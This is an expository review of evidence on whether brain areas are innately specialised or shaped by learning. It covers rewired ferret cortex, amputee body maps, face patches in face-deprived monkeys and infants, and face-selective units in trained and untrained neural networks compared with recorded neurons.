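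| Measure | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual response |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Main direction of connections | Side to side | Side to side | Front to back |
| Regularity of connections | High | Intermediate | Low |

No one had operated on the cortex itself, so the new input must have caused these changes. Sharma and colleagues took the remaining differences from visual cortex as a sign that there are limits to what input can do. But the input also differed, because most retinal fibres that reach the rewired area come from W cells, whereas normal visual cortex gets its signals from two other classes of retinal cell, X and Y. Visual cortex supplied only by W cells might also develop an untidy map.

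### Whether the ferrets saw the light

A visual map in the auditory cortex is of little use to a ferret unless the rest of its brain can interpret the signals. In 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether it can, using ferrets rewired in only one half of the brain. Each half deals mainly with the opposite side of the visual scene, so these animals had a normal side and a rewired side.

Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the logic of the test. The researchers trained the ferrets to go one way for a light and the other way for a sound, showing the lights only on the normal side. Then they showed lights on the rewired side. If the ferrets had experienced these lights as sounds, they would have gone the way they had learned for sounds, but they went the way they had learned for lights.

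Some signals might still have reached the visual cortex by the ordinary route, so the researchers also made lesions. Destroying the visual thalamus in the rewired half of the brain had no significant effect on performance. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced responses to light but not to sound, presumably because the other half of the brain could still process sound. Makin and Krakauer reject the usual interpretation of these experiments in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), but even they call this "a powerful demonstration" that the rewired area helped to drive visual behaviour.

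The ferrets could also discriminate striped patterns through the rewired pathway, though not stripes as fine as the normal pathway can resolve.

Mind Hacks concludes that the animals experienced the light as visual, but the test shows only that they treated it as more like a light than a sound. They had lived with the rewired pathway since birth, so they could have learned that its signals changed when they moved their eyes, as visual signals do. The lesions show that the rewired cortex was necessary, but it may not have been sufficient, because it could have passed signals on to undamaged visual areas.

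### One learning method for every sense

Supporters of the universal learning hypothesis saw the ferrets as strong evidence. They reasoned that if auditory cortex can learn to process vision, the whole cortex may use one learning method. Cannell also cited people who learn to see through a device that presses images onto the tongue, and blind people who navigate by echoes. He considered all three examples together decisive against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex.

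Some blind people can find their way around obstacles with sound alone. They use echolocation, making a sound such as a tongue click and listening to how it returns from nearby objects. In Cannell's interpretation, their visual cortex has learned to do the calculations that echolocation requires.

Brain scans show activity in blind people's visual cortex when they listen to complex sounds or read Braille. But Makin and Krakauer point out that sighted people who train in echolocation come to perform as well as blind people. The skill therefore doesn't require a visual cortex that is free from visual processing. This doesn't settle what a blind echolocator's visual cortex is doing, since an area can contribute to a skill that people could also learn without it.

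Braille provides a more direct test, because researchers have disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses while blind people read. In one experiment the pulses doubled the number of errors, which suggests that the area was contributing to reading. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of this result because the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the brain's touch area, which reading by touch must surely involve. In a later study, pulses over the visual cortex also disrupted blind people's processing of word meanings, so the effect on Braille may have had little to do with touch. Repeated pulses also affect areas beyond the place where researchers apply them.

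A reader of Cannell's essay objected that none of these substitutes works as well as the original region, and the ferrets' coarser vision and untidy maps support that objection. It counts against the idea that any piece of cortex can do any job equally well, but the universal learning hypothesis doesn't depend on that idea, because it allows for some innate differences between areas. The same reader suggested that the original regions, still present and working, might be doing the job, with signals reaching them by a new route. This is less plausible for the ferrets, since electrodes picked up visual responses in the auditory cortex itself and the behaviour collapsed without it.

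### The case against cortical reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer argue that neuroscientists have misread the ferret experiments along with most other famous cases of brain areas changing their jobs. They accept that connections grow stronger and weaker with experience, and that this happens more easily early in life. They reject reorganisation, by which they mean that an area acquires a function for which it previously had no capacity. To count as reorganisation, a change must meet three criteria:

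1. The area receives a new kind of input or, in the case of movement areas, produces a new kind of output.
2. It performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal animal.
3. The rest of the brain uses the new input and computation to guide behaviour.

The ferrets meet the first criterion, but only because of an operation that has no natural equivalent. The map of angles appears to meet the second. Makin and Krakauer consider the third unmet because a ferret can detect a light without using neurons that prefer particular angles. The auditory cortex might simply have used a general ability to detect incoming signals when it received them from a new source.

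That criticism is fair for the main test but less convincing for the test with striped patterns, which required the ferrets to pick up some detail of an image. Neither test shows that the ferrets used the map of angles. To find out, researchers could train rewired ferrets to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones, then remove the auditory cortex and test them again.

Makin and Krakauer attribute the result to circuits that the visual and auditory cortex already share. In both areas, fibres from the thalamus enter the same layer, connections among neurons amplify the signal, and inhibition between neighbours sharpens it. They quote an earlier suggestion by Sur's group that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality" (the sense involved). They write that it is an open question whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal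 cortex, at the front of the brain, which lacks these features.

They argue more broadly that experience strengthens capacities an area already has and does not replace them. In a textbook example of apparent takeover, kittens grow up with one eye covered, and nearly all the neurons in their visual cortex then respond only to the open eye. But in normal kittens most neurons in this area already respond to both eyes, so input from the open eye only had to strengthen existing connections.

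Deaf cats are a closer comparison with the ferrets, because their auditory cortex loses its normal input without any rerouting of fibres from the eye. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision and at detecting motion. When researchers temporarily cooled an auditory area that normally locates sounds, the deaf cats lost their advantage in locating things by sight. The area was still used to find where things are, but now by sight instead of sound. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no significant effect on the cats' vision. In a similar experiment on cats deafened soon after birth, cooling one of the visual areas abolished performance on the visual task in both deaf and hearing cats, so the auditory cortex could not replace that area.

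Deprived areas also keep much of their original function. When researchers gave deaf cats cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, one of the auditory areas that had helped with vision responded to sound much as it does in hearing cats. Some children born with dense cataracts had surgery as late as age 12 and could immediately see something. They were also susceptible to an illusion that depends on perspective. However, some light may have passed through the cataracts, so their visual cortex may have had some experience before surgery.

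New pathways between the senses may also be rare in nature. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* (2024) notes that animal studies find fibres from another sense in the visual thalamus only when something has disrupted the normal growth of fibres from the eye. One study found no such fibres in mice that had lost their eyes at birth, and suggested that spontaneous activity in the retina before birth might be enough to commit the visual thalamus to sight.

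All this evidence makes it unlikely that sensory areas readily change function when their input disappears. But strengthening existing connections poorly describes what happened in the ferrets, because the long connections within the auditory cortex had not yet formed when the visual signals arrived, and they then grew in a different pattern. Makin and Krakauer accept that early input can shape the organisation of an area in this way, which is in tension with their conclusion that the assignment of functions to areas is "likely to be largely fixed at birth".

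### Brain maps before and after an amputation

Much of the evidence for reorganisation in adults comes from the brain area that handles touch, which contains a map of the body with the hand next to the face. After monkeys lost all feeling from an arm, neurons in the hand area began to respond to touch on the face, so the face seemed to have taken over the unused area. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* (2020) attributes many of the shifts in monkeys' body maps to inputs that were already present but hidden. After researchers cut a nerve in the hand, for instance, most of the change appeared at once, too soon for new fibres to have grown.

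The human evidence is mixed. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination* (2017), researchers brushed the faces of people who had lost an arm, and 42.1% felt something in the missing hand. They took this as a sign that the brain's representation of the face had moved into the hand area. Makin and Krakauer reply that people may report such sensations because the experimenter seems to expect them. In carefully controlled experiments, amputees reported them no more often than other people did.

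Most brain-scanning studies had compared amputees with other people, which can't show how any one person's brain has changed. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues (2025) instead scanned the same three adults before and after surgery. Each participant had two scans before the operation and others three and six months after it. One returned for another scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms served as a comparison group.

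In the scanner, participants moved their fingers, lips and toes. After the operation they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which they could still feel vividly. The muscles in what remained of the arm contracted, which showed that these were real attempts. For each finger, the pattern of brain activity six months after surgery closely matched the pattern before it, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91.

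The researchers also trained a program on scans from before surgery to recognise which finger a person was moving, then tested it on the missing fingers. At the last scan, it was right 89% of the time for the participant scanned six months after surgery, 90% for the one scanned after 18 months and 67% for the one scanned after five years, all well above chance. Activity from the lips did not spread into the hand area. Lip activity in that area was no stronger in 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, so a takeover over decades also looks unlikely.

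The study has only three participants, but it is the most direct evidence so far that losing an arm in adulthood leaves the large-scale map intact. Some finer detail may have faded, because in two of the three, brain activity for different fingers was harder to tell apart at the last scan than before surgery, though longer gaps between scans could explain this. Some researchers argue that an old map can survive while new responses develop alongside it. Schone and colleagues note that an earlier study did find remapping in children.

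The result shows that an adult's map can change only so far, but it is little evidence of how the map arose. These participants had used their hands for years before surgery. A map learned in infancy might be just as stable as one specified by the genome.

### How much depends on the input

Timing explains much of the difference between the ferret and amputee results. The ferrets' auditory cortex received visual signals before its internal connections had grown, whereas the amputees lost an arm after their maps had been in place for years. Input can therefore strongly affect how a sensory area develops, even if it cannot turn a mature area into another kind.

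In the ferrets, input determined what the neurons responded to, the direction of their long connections and how the animals classified a light. This is hard to reconcile with strict evolved modularity, in which auditory cortex inherits circuits that work only for sound. The evidence is weaker against the view that evolution tunes each area for its usual sense. Such tuning would explain the untidy map and the coarser vision, but so might the unusual retinal cells. Researchers would have to compare auditory and visual cortex with the same retinal input to distinguish these explanations.

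The auditory cortex could use visual signals because its inherited circuits were already similar to those of the visual cortex. Those circuits were therefore never dedicated to hearing, so the similarity doesn't support the argument by critics of neural networks that a general mind needs dedicated machinery for each sense. Much of what is special to each sense must lie earlier, in the eye, the ear and the pathways that carry their signals to the cortex.

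A shared circuit does not prove that two areas learn by the same method, because they could adjust their connections by different rules. The ferret experiments moved signals only from one primary sensory area to another, so they do not show that areas for planning or language could exchange functions.

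## Face-selective regions in monkeys, people and trained networks

The ferret experiments concerned the first areas of cortex to receive signals from the eye and the ear. Further along the visual pathway, monkeys and people have areas that respond mainly to one category, such as faces, hands or places. Face areas are the most studied, and supporters of evolved modularity often cite them as innate modules. Researchers can test that idea by controlling whether a young animal sees faces, and by checking whether similar specialisation appears in a network that no one designed for it.

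### The argument from position

A face-selective region is a patch of cortex that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. To find one, researchers scan the brain of a person or monkey viewing pictures of faces and objects, and look for tissue that is more active when the pictures show faces. The best-known region in people is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. Macaque monkeys have about five such patches along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain.

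The fusiform face area lies in nearly the same place in every adult. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) note in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* that some researchers infer from this that the region develops without visual experience. If people had to learn to recognise faces from experience, the region might develop in a different place in each person. Natural selection could also have favoured an inborn face region, since social animals need to recognise each other.

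But some regions that form only through learning also have consistent positions. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) gives several examples. People who can read have a region for text in a consistent place, which people who can't read lack. Children who played the video game Pokémon intensively developed regions selective for its characters. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed regions for those symbols, also in consistent places. A region for Pokémon can't have evolved, so something innate must influence where a region forms without determining what it responds to. The question is whether face regions form in the same way.

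### Monkeys that grew up without seeing faces

The face patches that scanners detect in macaques develop after birth. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned four infants repeatedly as they grew up. The patches became clear at around 200 days of age and then stayed in the same places. At one month, the same tissue already responded more to films of monkeys' faces than to films of scenes such as traffic, but it responded about as strongly to pixelated versions of the faces, so it was not yet selective for faces as such. It became selective mainly by responding less to other things.

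These infants had seen faces from birth. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see faces. Staff wore welders' masks whenever they fed, handled or played with the infants, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the infants could still hear and smell them. The infants had toys and moving, fur-covered surrogate mothers, and were lively and curious. The researchers compared them with four monkeys raised with other monkeys.

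| Measure | Normally raised monkeys | Monkeys that saw no faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face patches | Four or five, in the usual places | Weak, variable or absent |
| Match between scans in the pattern of face responses | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Match between scans in the pattern of hand responses | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Average volume of hand-selective tissue | 202 mm³ | 311 mm³ |
| Regions for bodies and scenes | Present | Present, in similar places |
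| What they looked at most in pictures with both | Faces | Hands |

The matches are correlations, where 1 would mean an identical pattern in every scan and 0 would mean no relation. The researchers left out tissue that responded more to objects than to faces. Including it would have made the face pattern seem more consistent than it was.

The damage was specific to faces. The monkeys still developed strong regions for hands, which they had seen often, including their own and the gloved hands of the staff. These regions were mostly deep in the groove, where hand regions normally lie, so they had probably not replaced the face regions. The usual face areas still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

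A defender of evolved modularity can argue that the monkeys were born with a face region and lost it through lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues answer that no one has found such a region at birth, or a genetic marker for one, and that the theory is almost impossible to disprove if an innate region can disappear without experience of faces. This last claim is too strong, because the theory still predicts that newborns will respond specifically to faces before they have learned anything about them. The rearing experiment didn't test this prediction, since the deprived monkeys were at least 151 days old when researchers first scanned them looking at pictures of faces.

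The evidence on where the monkeys looked has the same timing problem. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that an interest in faces is learned, because the deprived monkeys preferred looking at hands. But they showed the monkeys no faces before 90 days of age, to avoid spoiling the experiment, and until then hands had been the monkeys' source of food and play. A weak preference for faces at birth could have faded by the time they were tested.

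In an earlier experiment, *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months and reported that they preferred photographs of faces before they had ever seen a real one. Arcaro and colleagues point out that this preference was statistically significant in the normally raised monkeys but not in the deprived ones. This makes Sugita's result weak evidence for an innate preference, but a non-significant result from a few animals doesn't show that there was none. Experience had a clearer effect. After a month of seeing either human or monkey faces, the deprived monkeys could tell apart faces of the species they had seen but had great difficulty with faces of the other species.

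Arcaro's monkeys later joined normal social groups, where they saw faces every day. Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested them two, three or five years after they joined. The monkey with five years of exposure no longer preferred to look at hands, but the other two still did. In all three, neurons in the region responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers also showed the monkeys 18 individuals with neutral or threatening expressions. In normally raised monkeys, the researchers could tell from the neurons' activity which individual or expression the animal was seeing. In the deprived monkeys, the neurons carried no significant information about either.

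Sharma et al. are somewhat more positive, reporting that face-deprived monkeys did acquire selectivity for faces after years of exposure, but with the same mixed responses and poor tuning. So this part of the cortex can still learn after infancy, but late learning did not produce a normal face region. The result doesn't favour either theory, because both an innate module and a general learning system could have an early period when experience matters most.

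### Babies and blind adults

Deen and colleagues (*Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, 2017) obtained usable brain scans from nine human babies aged three to eight months. Eight of them had regions selective for faces or scenes, arranged much as in adults. Arcaro and colleagues objected that such early "face" regions respond as well to objects as to faces, as they did in the month-old monkeys.

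Later studies made stricter comparisons. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, combined scans of 65 babies aged 2.6 to 9.6 months, who watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes, and found selectivity for faces. One weakness of this line of work is that it has used few films. *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* notes that an earlier study by Kosakowski's group used 18 clips of eight children, so the babies might have been responding to something peculiar to those clips. That paper also reports face selectivity in the young infants it studied. Arcaro and Livingstone raise a different worry, that films of faces and films of scenes differ in the amount of movement and where it occurs on the screen.

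In the largest study, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, researchers scanned more than 100 babies and found that activity in high-level visual cortex already differed between categories of things at two months. Many of the images that produced similar activity in the babies also produced similar activity in an artificial network. The researchers concluded that a system could learn such categories from what it sees.

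A two-month-old has spent many hours looking at faces from close range, so none of these scans can exclude learning, though there was little time for it. The review *Face detection mechanisms* describes scalp recordings of electrical activity in babies one to four days old. These showed selective responses to face-like patterns, which seemed to come partly from the cortex. Scalp recordings locate activity only approximately, and responding to a simple pattern is much less than recognising faces. But this is the best evidence that something in people favours faces almost from birth. Livingstone accepts that structures below the cortex may drive early looking at faces, and rejects only the idea of an innate face template.

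Whatever face selectivity is present at first continues to develop for years. *Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain regions* describes evidence that the fusiform face area becomes more selective during childhood, mainly because it responds less to things other than faces. The monkeys' face patches developed in the same way.

Blind adults give a different kind of evidence, because they have never learned about faces by looking at them. Plaza and colleagues worked with six people who had lost their sight at birth or before the age of two, using a device that turns the picture from a head-mounted camera into sound. Each of 64 points in the picture has its own tone. The pitch rises from bottom to top and from left to right, and the balance between the ears also shows how far left or right a point is. For example, a line at the bottom left becomes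 a mixture of low tones, mainly in the left ear.

After ten hours of training, the participants could recognise simple drawings of faces, houses and geometrical shapes by ear. In the scanner they heard pairs of drawings, such as two happy faces or a happy face and a sad one, and judged whether the two were the same. Each drawing had two soundtracks, so participants couldn't answer just by matching the sounds. Faces activated the left fusiform face area more than the other drawings did.

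The study had only six participants, so the result needs repeating. Three of them may also have seen faces in their first two years, though they didn't remember it. But the result agrees with *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, which studied people blind from birth. When these participants explored 3D-printed faces and other objects by touch, faces produced selective responses in the same part of the brain.

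These findings show that a face region can develop without sight, but not that it can develop without experience of faces. Blind people know faces from touch, including their own, and Plaza's participants had just spent hours learning to recognise them. Plaza and colleagues suggest that the region depends on learning the geometry of a face through whatever sense is available. Another study of faces turned into sound, *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, favours an explanation that relies more on innate structure, in which the region has a hard-wired preference for a certain kind of computation and performs it on input from any sense.

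The findings in blind adults are difficult to reconcile with those in the monkeys, which had no normal face region even though they too could touch their own faces. But the researchers tested the monkeys only with pictures, while the blind participants used a sense they had used to learn about faces.

### A rough map at birth

Arcaro and Livingstone propose that babies inherit a rough map of visual space, and that experience determines what each part comes to respond to. In this map, neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring points on the cortex, with the centre of gaze in one part and the edges in others. Scans of newborn monkeys and people show copies of the map throughout the visual system, including in the areas that will later respond to faces.

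Neurons' preferences also vary across the map. Those that handle the centre of gaze respond to small parts of the scene and so favour fine detail and tight curves, while those that handle the edges of the visual field cover larger areas and favour long, straight contours. A young animal tends to look straight at faces, perhaps because they move and because food and comfort come with them. Faces therefore repeatedly activate the central part of the map, while their surroundings activate the outer parts. Connections that are often active grow stronger, and neighbouring neurons with similar responses reinforce each other until they form a distinct patch.

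The findings in monkeys fit this account well. In the normally raised monkeys, most face patches were in the part of the map for the centre of gaze, and scene regions were in the outer parts. These monkeys had begun to look mainly at faces months before the patches appeared. The deprived monkeys had a normal map of visual space but lacked the experience of seeing faces that, on this account, a face patch needs to form. The account also applies to regions for text and symbols, which people and monkeys look at directly.

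This account explains findings from blind people less well. Their visual cortex seems to keep its map of space, but that doesn't explain why touching a face activates the usual face area. The region may also inherit connections to particular parts of the brain, such as those that deal with social life. A slight innate preference for faces is also compatible with the account. The account predicts that if a monkey only ever saw faces out of the corner of its eye, its face patches would form in a different part of the map. No one has reported such an experiment.

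If the compromise is right, people are born with a layout and some simple preferences, and they learn most of what their face regions encode. Networks also have a layout before training. The compromise is much closer to the universal learning hypothesis than to evolved modularity.

### A network trained on faces and objects

Brains might process faces separately from other objects because evolution made them that way, or because separation is a good solution to the problem. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) tested the second explanation in networks, which have no evolutionary history with faces. The networks had a standard 16-layer convolutional design. One learned to identify individual people from photographs, another learned to sort objects into categories, and a third learned both tasks with a single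 set of weights, none of which were reserved for faces.

The network trained on objects was poor at recognising people, and the one trained on people was poor at recognising objects. The features that distinguish a chair from a car apparently give little help in telling two people apart. The third network needed both kinds of feature. To find out how it combined them, the researchers ran a lesion test, similar to studying the effects of brain damage. They switched off the units that mattered most for one task and measured how much performance fell on each. In the later layers, this mainly harmed the task those units mattered most for, whether it was recognising faces or objects. The early layers did general visual processing for both tasks.

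"We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," said Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*. She concluded that the brain has a separate system for faces because that is what an optimised solution looks like. The experiment shows that specialisation can arise without an innate module, but the same solution could also have evolved and become encoded in the genome. Dobs and colleagues also found varying degrees of separation for other categories.

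The researchers did give the network a reason to specialise, by training it on photographs labelled with each person's identity and penalising it for confusing two people. A baby doesn't get labelled photographs, but it might have an innate interest in telling people apart. In that case, evolution would have supplied the goal and the face region would have developed through experience, as in the theory that evolution provides the cortex with cost functions.

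Training goals also affect finer details. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in things such as electrical sockets. They compared five networks with the same architecture but different training. Only the network trained both to identify people and to categorise objects relied on face-like features, such as "eyes", when it mistook an object for a face. A network trained to categorise objects and detect faces, but not to tell people apart, did not rely on them.

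### Specialised units without labels

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet, an older eight-layer network, on 1.2 million varied photographs without labels. Nothing in the training data indicated which photographs contained a face, or that categories existed. The network received two altered copies of each photograph, and training adjusted its weights to make its representations of the two copies alike while keeping the numbers within each representation as independent as possible.

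The researchers then showed the network the same pictures that neuroscientists use to locate such regions in brain scans. They found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these four categories. The units stayed selective for the same categories when the researchers tested them on 400 new images, which were in colour instead of grey.

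To test whether the groups of units had different functions, the researchers added an output layer that classified photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was among its top five guesses 61.5% of the time. They then switched off one group at a time, such as all the face units or all the scene units, and recorded how much accuracy fell for each category. If the groups had the same function, switching off any of them would reduce accuracy for the same categories, and the correlation between their effects would be close to 1. The average correlation was 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21.

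Neuroscientists take this pattern as evidence of modules when they see it after brain damage, but here it arose from one general learning rule. The test measured only how well the network categorised images, not whether it could tell one person from another, so it doesn't show that the network had anything like a person's ability to recognise faces. Prince and colleagues argue that the specialised units are parts of a single code for all images, and that their selectivity depends on the images the network was trained on.

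That dependence has limits. In a network version of the monkey experiment, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet after removing every photograph that contained a face, as reported in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. The network still developed face-selective units, although they were less specific than usual. It showed no significant loss in its ability to detect faces or tell them apart, apparently because the features it had learned from other things were good enough.

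The monkeys lost much more from the same kind of deprivation, so a network of this type is a poor model of how a monkey's face region develops. The result is still encouraging for the separate question of what networks need, because the network could handle a category without innate knowledge or experience of it.

### Face-selective units before any training

Some face-selective units appear without training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. An average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces. The statistical test would produce only about one false positive per thousand units, or 43 in total, so chance can't explain them all.

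The units also responded more to new faces than to objects. They responded less when the researchers scrambled the parts of a face, so they were not just detecting an eye or a mouth. Similar units appeared in many kinds of random networks, including some with far smaller or larger weights. Other units responded more strongly to other categories, such as flowers.

A random network can have face-selective units because it combines the features of an image in a huge number of ways, and some combinations happen to respond to a rounded shape with dark patches in the right places. The architecture also helps, since several layers of local filters are a reasonable way to process pictures. Baek and colleagues found hardly any face-selective units in the first two layers and more in each later one.

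Selectivity is therefore weak evidence of purpose. A selective unit responds more, on average, to one set of pictures than to another. This doesn't show that the unit was designed or trained for faces, that the rest of the network uses its signal, or that the signal could distinguish two people. Selectivity also depends on the choice of pictures. Prince and colleagues also tested an untrained AlexNet, and 14.6% of the units in the late layer they studied passed the test for one of the four categories. These units were much less selective than those in the trained network, and their selectivity disappeared with the new set of images. Baek's units did generalise, perhaps because they came from a different layer and were tested with more closely matched pictures.

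Researchers have found individual face-selective neurons in chicks and in monkeys less than six weeks old. Baek and colleagues suggest that random connections between layers of neurons could be enough to produce these cells. If so, newborns could have them without any information about faces in the genome, and experience could then strengthen the useful ones.

### Networks with a physical layout

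The groups of specialised units in these networks are not anatomical regions, because an ordinary network has no physical map. A programmer could shuffle the units within a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. In a convolutional layer, units do correspond to places in the image, but those that detect different features at the same place have no order. A connection between any two units also takes the same amount of computation, however the computer stores them.

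Long connections in a brain take up space, use energy and delay signals, so it helps to keep neurons that often work together close to each other. Trained networks don't have this reason to form clusters.

Researchers can create a similar pressure in networks by assigning each unit a position on an imaginary sheet and adding a penalty to the loss function when neighbouring units differ too much. Lu, Doerig and colleagues did this with image networks in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation and human visual behaviour* (2025). They also dropped the convolutional rule that the same weights apply everywhere in the image, so that each part of the sheet could learn its own features. The networks developed smooth maps of preferred angles, like those in visual cortex, and clusters of units selective for particular categories.

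The method works for language too. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict the next word, with an added penalty when nearby units responded differently. Its units formed clusters for different kinds of word, including some that responded more to verbs and others more to nouns, as researchers have found in the human brain.

Some clustering is expected in these models because the penalty rewards it. It is more interesting that the categories came from the training data, and that nobody specified where a face cluster or a verb cluster should go. The penalty affects only the layout. Dobs's network separated faces from objects without a penalty, so a network can divide labour as brains do without gathering each kind of work in one place.

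## Artificial networks compared with recorded neurons

Networks with face-selective units resemble the brain in how they divide their work. A stricter test is whether a network can predict how strongly a particular neuron will respond to a particular picture. If a network comes to match recorded neurons just by learning a task, evolution may not have had to specify the matching features in advance. But people design networks, often with the brain in mind, so a resemblance can come from the design instead of the learning. Studies of vision and navigation show that it can be hard to tell which is responsible.

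### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some of these neurons, which they called simple cells, fired when an edge at a particular angle appeared in a particular place. Others, called complex cells, fired for an edge at the right angle anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

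Kunihiko Fukushima turned this proposal into a network in 1980, alternating layers of the two kinds. Later convolutional networks kept this layout. Layers that detect patterns feed into layers that merge the results from neighbouring places, so units in later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. Training determines what the patterns are, but the layout comes from biology, so such a network should resemble visual cortex to some extent even before training.

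### How to predict a neuron's response

No single unit in a network corresponds to a given neuron in a monkey. Researchers therefore construct a stand-in for each neuron by combining many units:

1. They show an animal a large set of pictures and record how strongly each neuron fires for each one.
2. They give the same pictures to a network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Using some of the pictures, they find the weighted sum of units that comes closest to the neuron's responses. This is a linear regression.
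4. They keep those weights fixed and predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures.
5. They compare the predictions with the recordings, correct for noise, and take the median score over all the neurons.

Only the weights in step 3 depend on the brain recordings. The network itself stays as it was.

The correction is necessary because a neuron's response varies each time the animal sees the same picture. No model can predict this random variation, so even a perfect model's score has a limit, called the noise ceiling. If a neuron's responses to different pictures have a variance of 10, and 2 of this is estimated to be noise from repeated showings, the explainable variance is 8. A model that accounts for 4 has explained 50% of it. In studies of people, researchers may instead set the ceiling by how well one person's brain activity predicts another's.

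In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) applied this method to two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 pictures of cars, chairs, faces and other objects, shown in varied positions and sizes against unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded activity at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects.

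The researchers first tested thousands of small convolutional networks. Those that sorted the pictures into eight categories more accurately also tended to predict the recordings better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks from a search for high accuracy. The researchers then searched for a more powerful network, using pictures of different objects, and found one with four layers. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. Its third layer explained 51.7% in V4, an area one stage earlier, and matched that area better than the top or bottom layer did.

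Accuracy alone did not account for the match. A hypothetical model given the correct category of every picture predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex less well than the network did, and explained almost nothing in V4.

The study is weaker evidence about learning than it may seem, because the connection weights in its thousands of small networks were random. The search adjusted 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the range from which the random weights came, and kept the designs that performed well. That is more like natural selection than learning from experience. Yamins and colleagues describe the inferior temporal cortex as the product of an "evolutionary/developmental process", which leaves open how much of it is innate.

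### What architecture explained and what training added

Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, separated the two contributions more directly. They used backpropagation to train an eight-layer convolutional network to sort photographs into 683 categories, and compared it with a network of the same design with random weights. They also showed 118 new photographs to fifteen people, using brain scans to locate the brain's responses and recordings of its magnetic fields to time them.

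The researchers compared patterns of similarity instead of predicting single neurons. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how much the brain's responses to the two differed, and how much each network layer's responses differed. A network matches the brain in this test if the same pairs produce similar responses in both. The degree of match is called representational alignment.

Even the untrained network matched the brain significantly, so architecture alone produced some resemblance. It matched the primary visual cortex better than the trained network did. Training improved the match with the inferior temporal cortex and with brain activity recorded more than about 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

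Training also affected the order of processing. For each layer, the researchers found the moment when it best matched the brain, then checked whether later layers matched at later moments. A positive correlation in the table means that they did.

| Network | Correlation between layer order and timing in the brain |
|---|---|
| Trained to recognise objects | 0.35 |
| Trained to recognise scenes | 0.44 |
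| Trained on photographs with random labels | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Trained on images of noise | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Untrained | −0.6 |

The brain's order appeared only with training on real categories, and even then the correlation was modest. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports a similar result from recordings in monkeys. For most trained networks, visual area V4 matched a later layer than the primary visual cortex did. Both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on some narrower tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles. The borrowed layout therefore explains part of the resemblance, mainly at the early stages of vision, while learning from realistic pictures explains more of it at later stages.

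### Whether better networks are still better models of the brain

The 2014 results suggested that researchers could model visual cortex by building networks that were better at recognising objects, but this approach no longer works reliably. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) review evidence that networks with very different architectures and training now match neural data about equally well. Better performance does not necessarily improve the match, and scores rarely reach the noise ceiling. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and found that larger networks continued to behave more like people, but their match with neurons levelled off.

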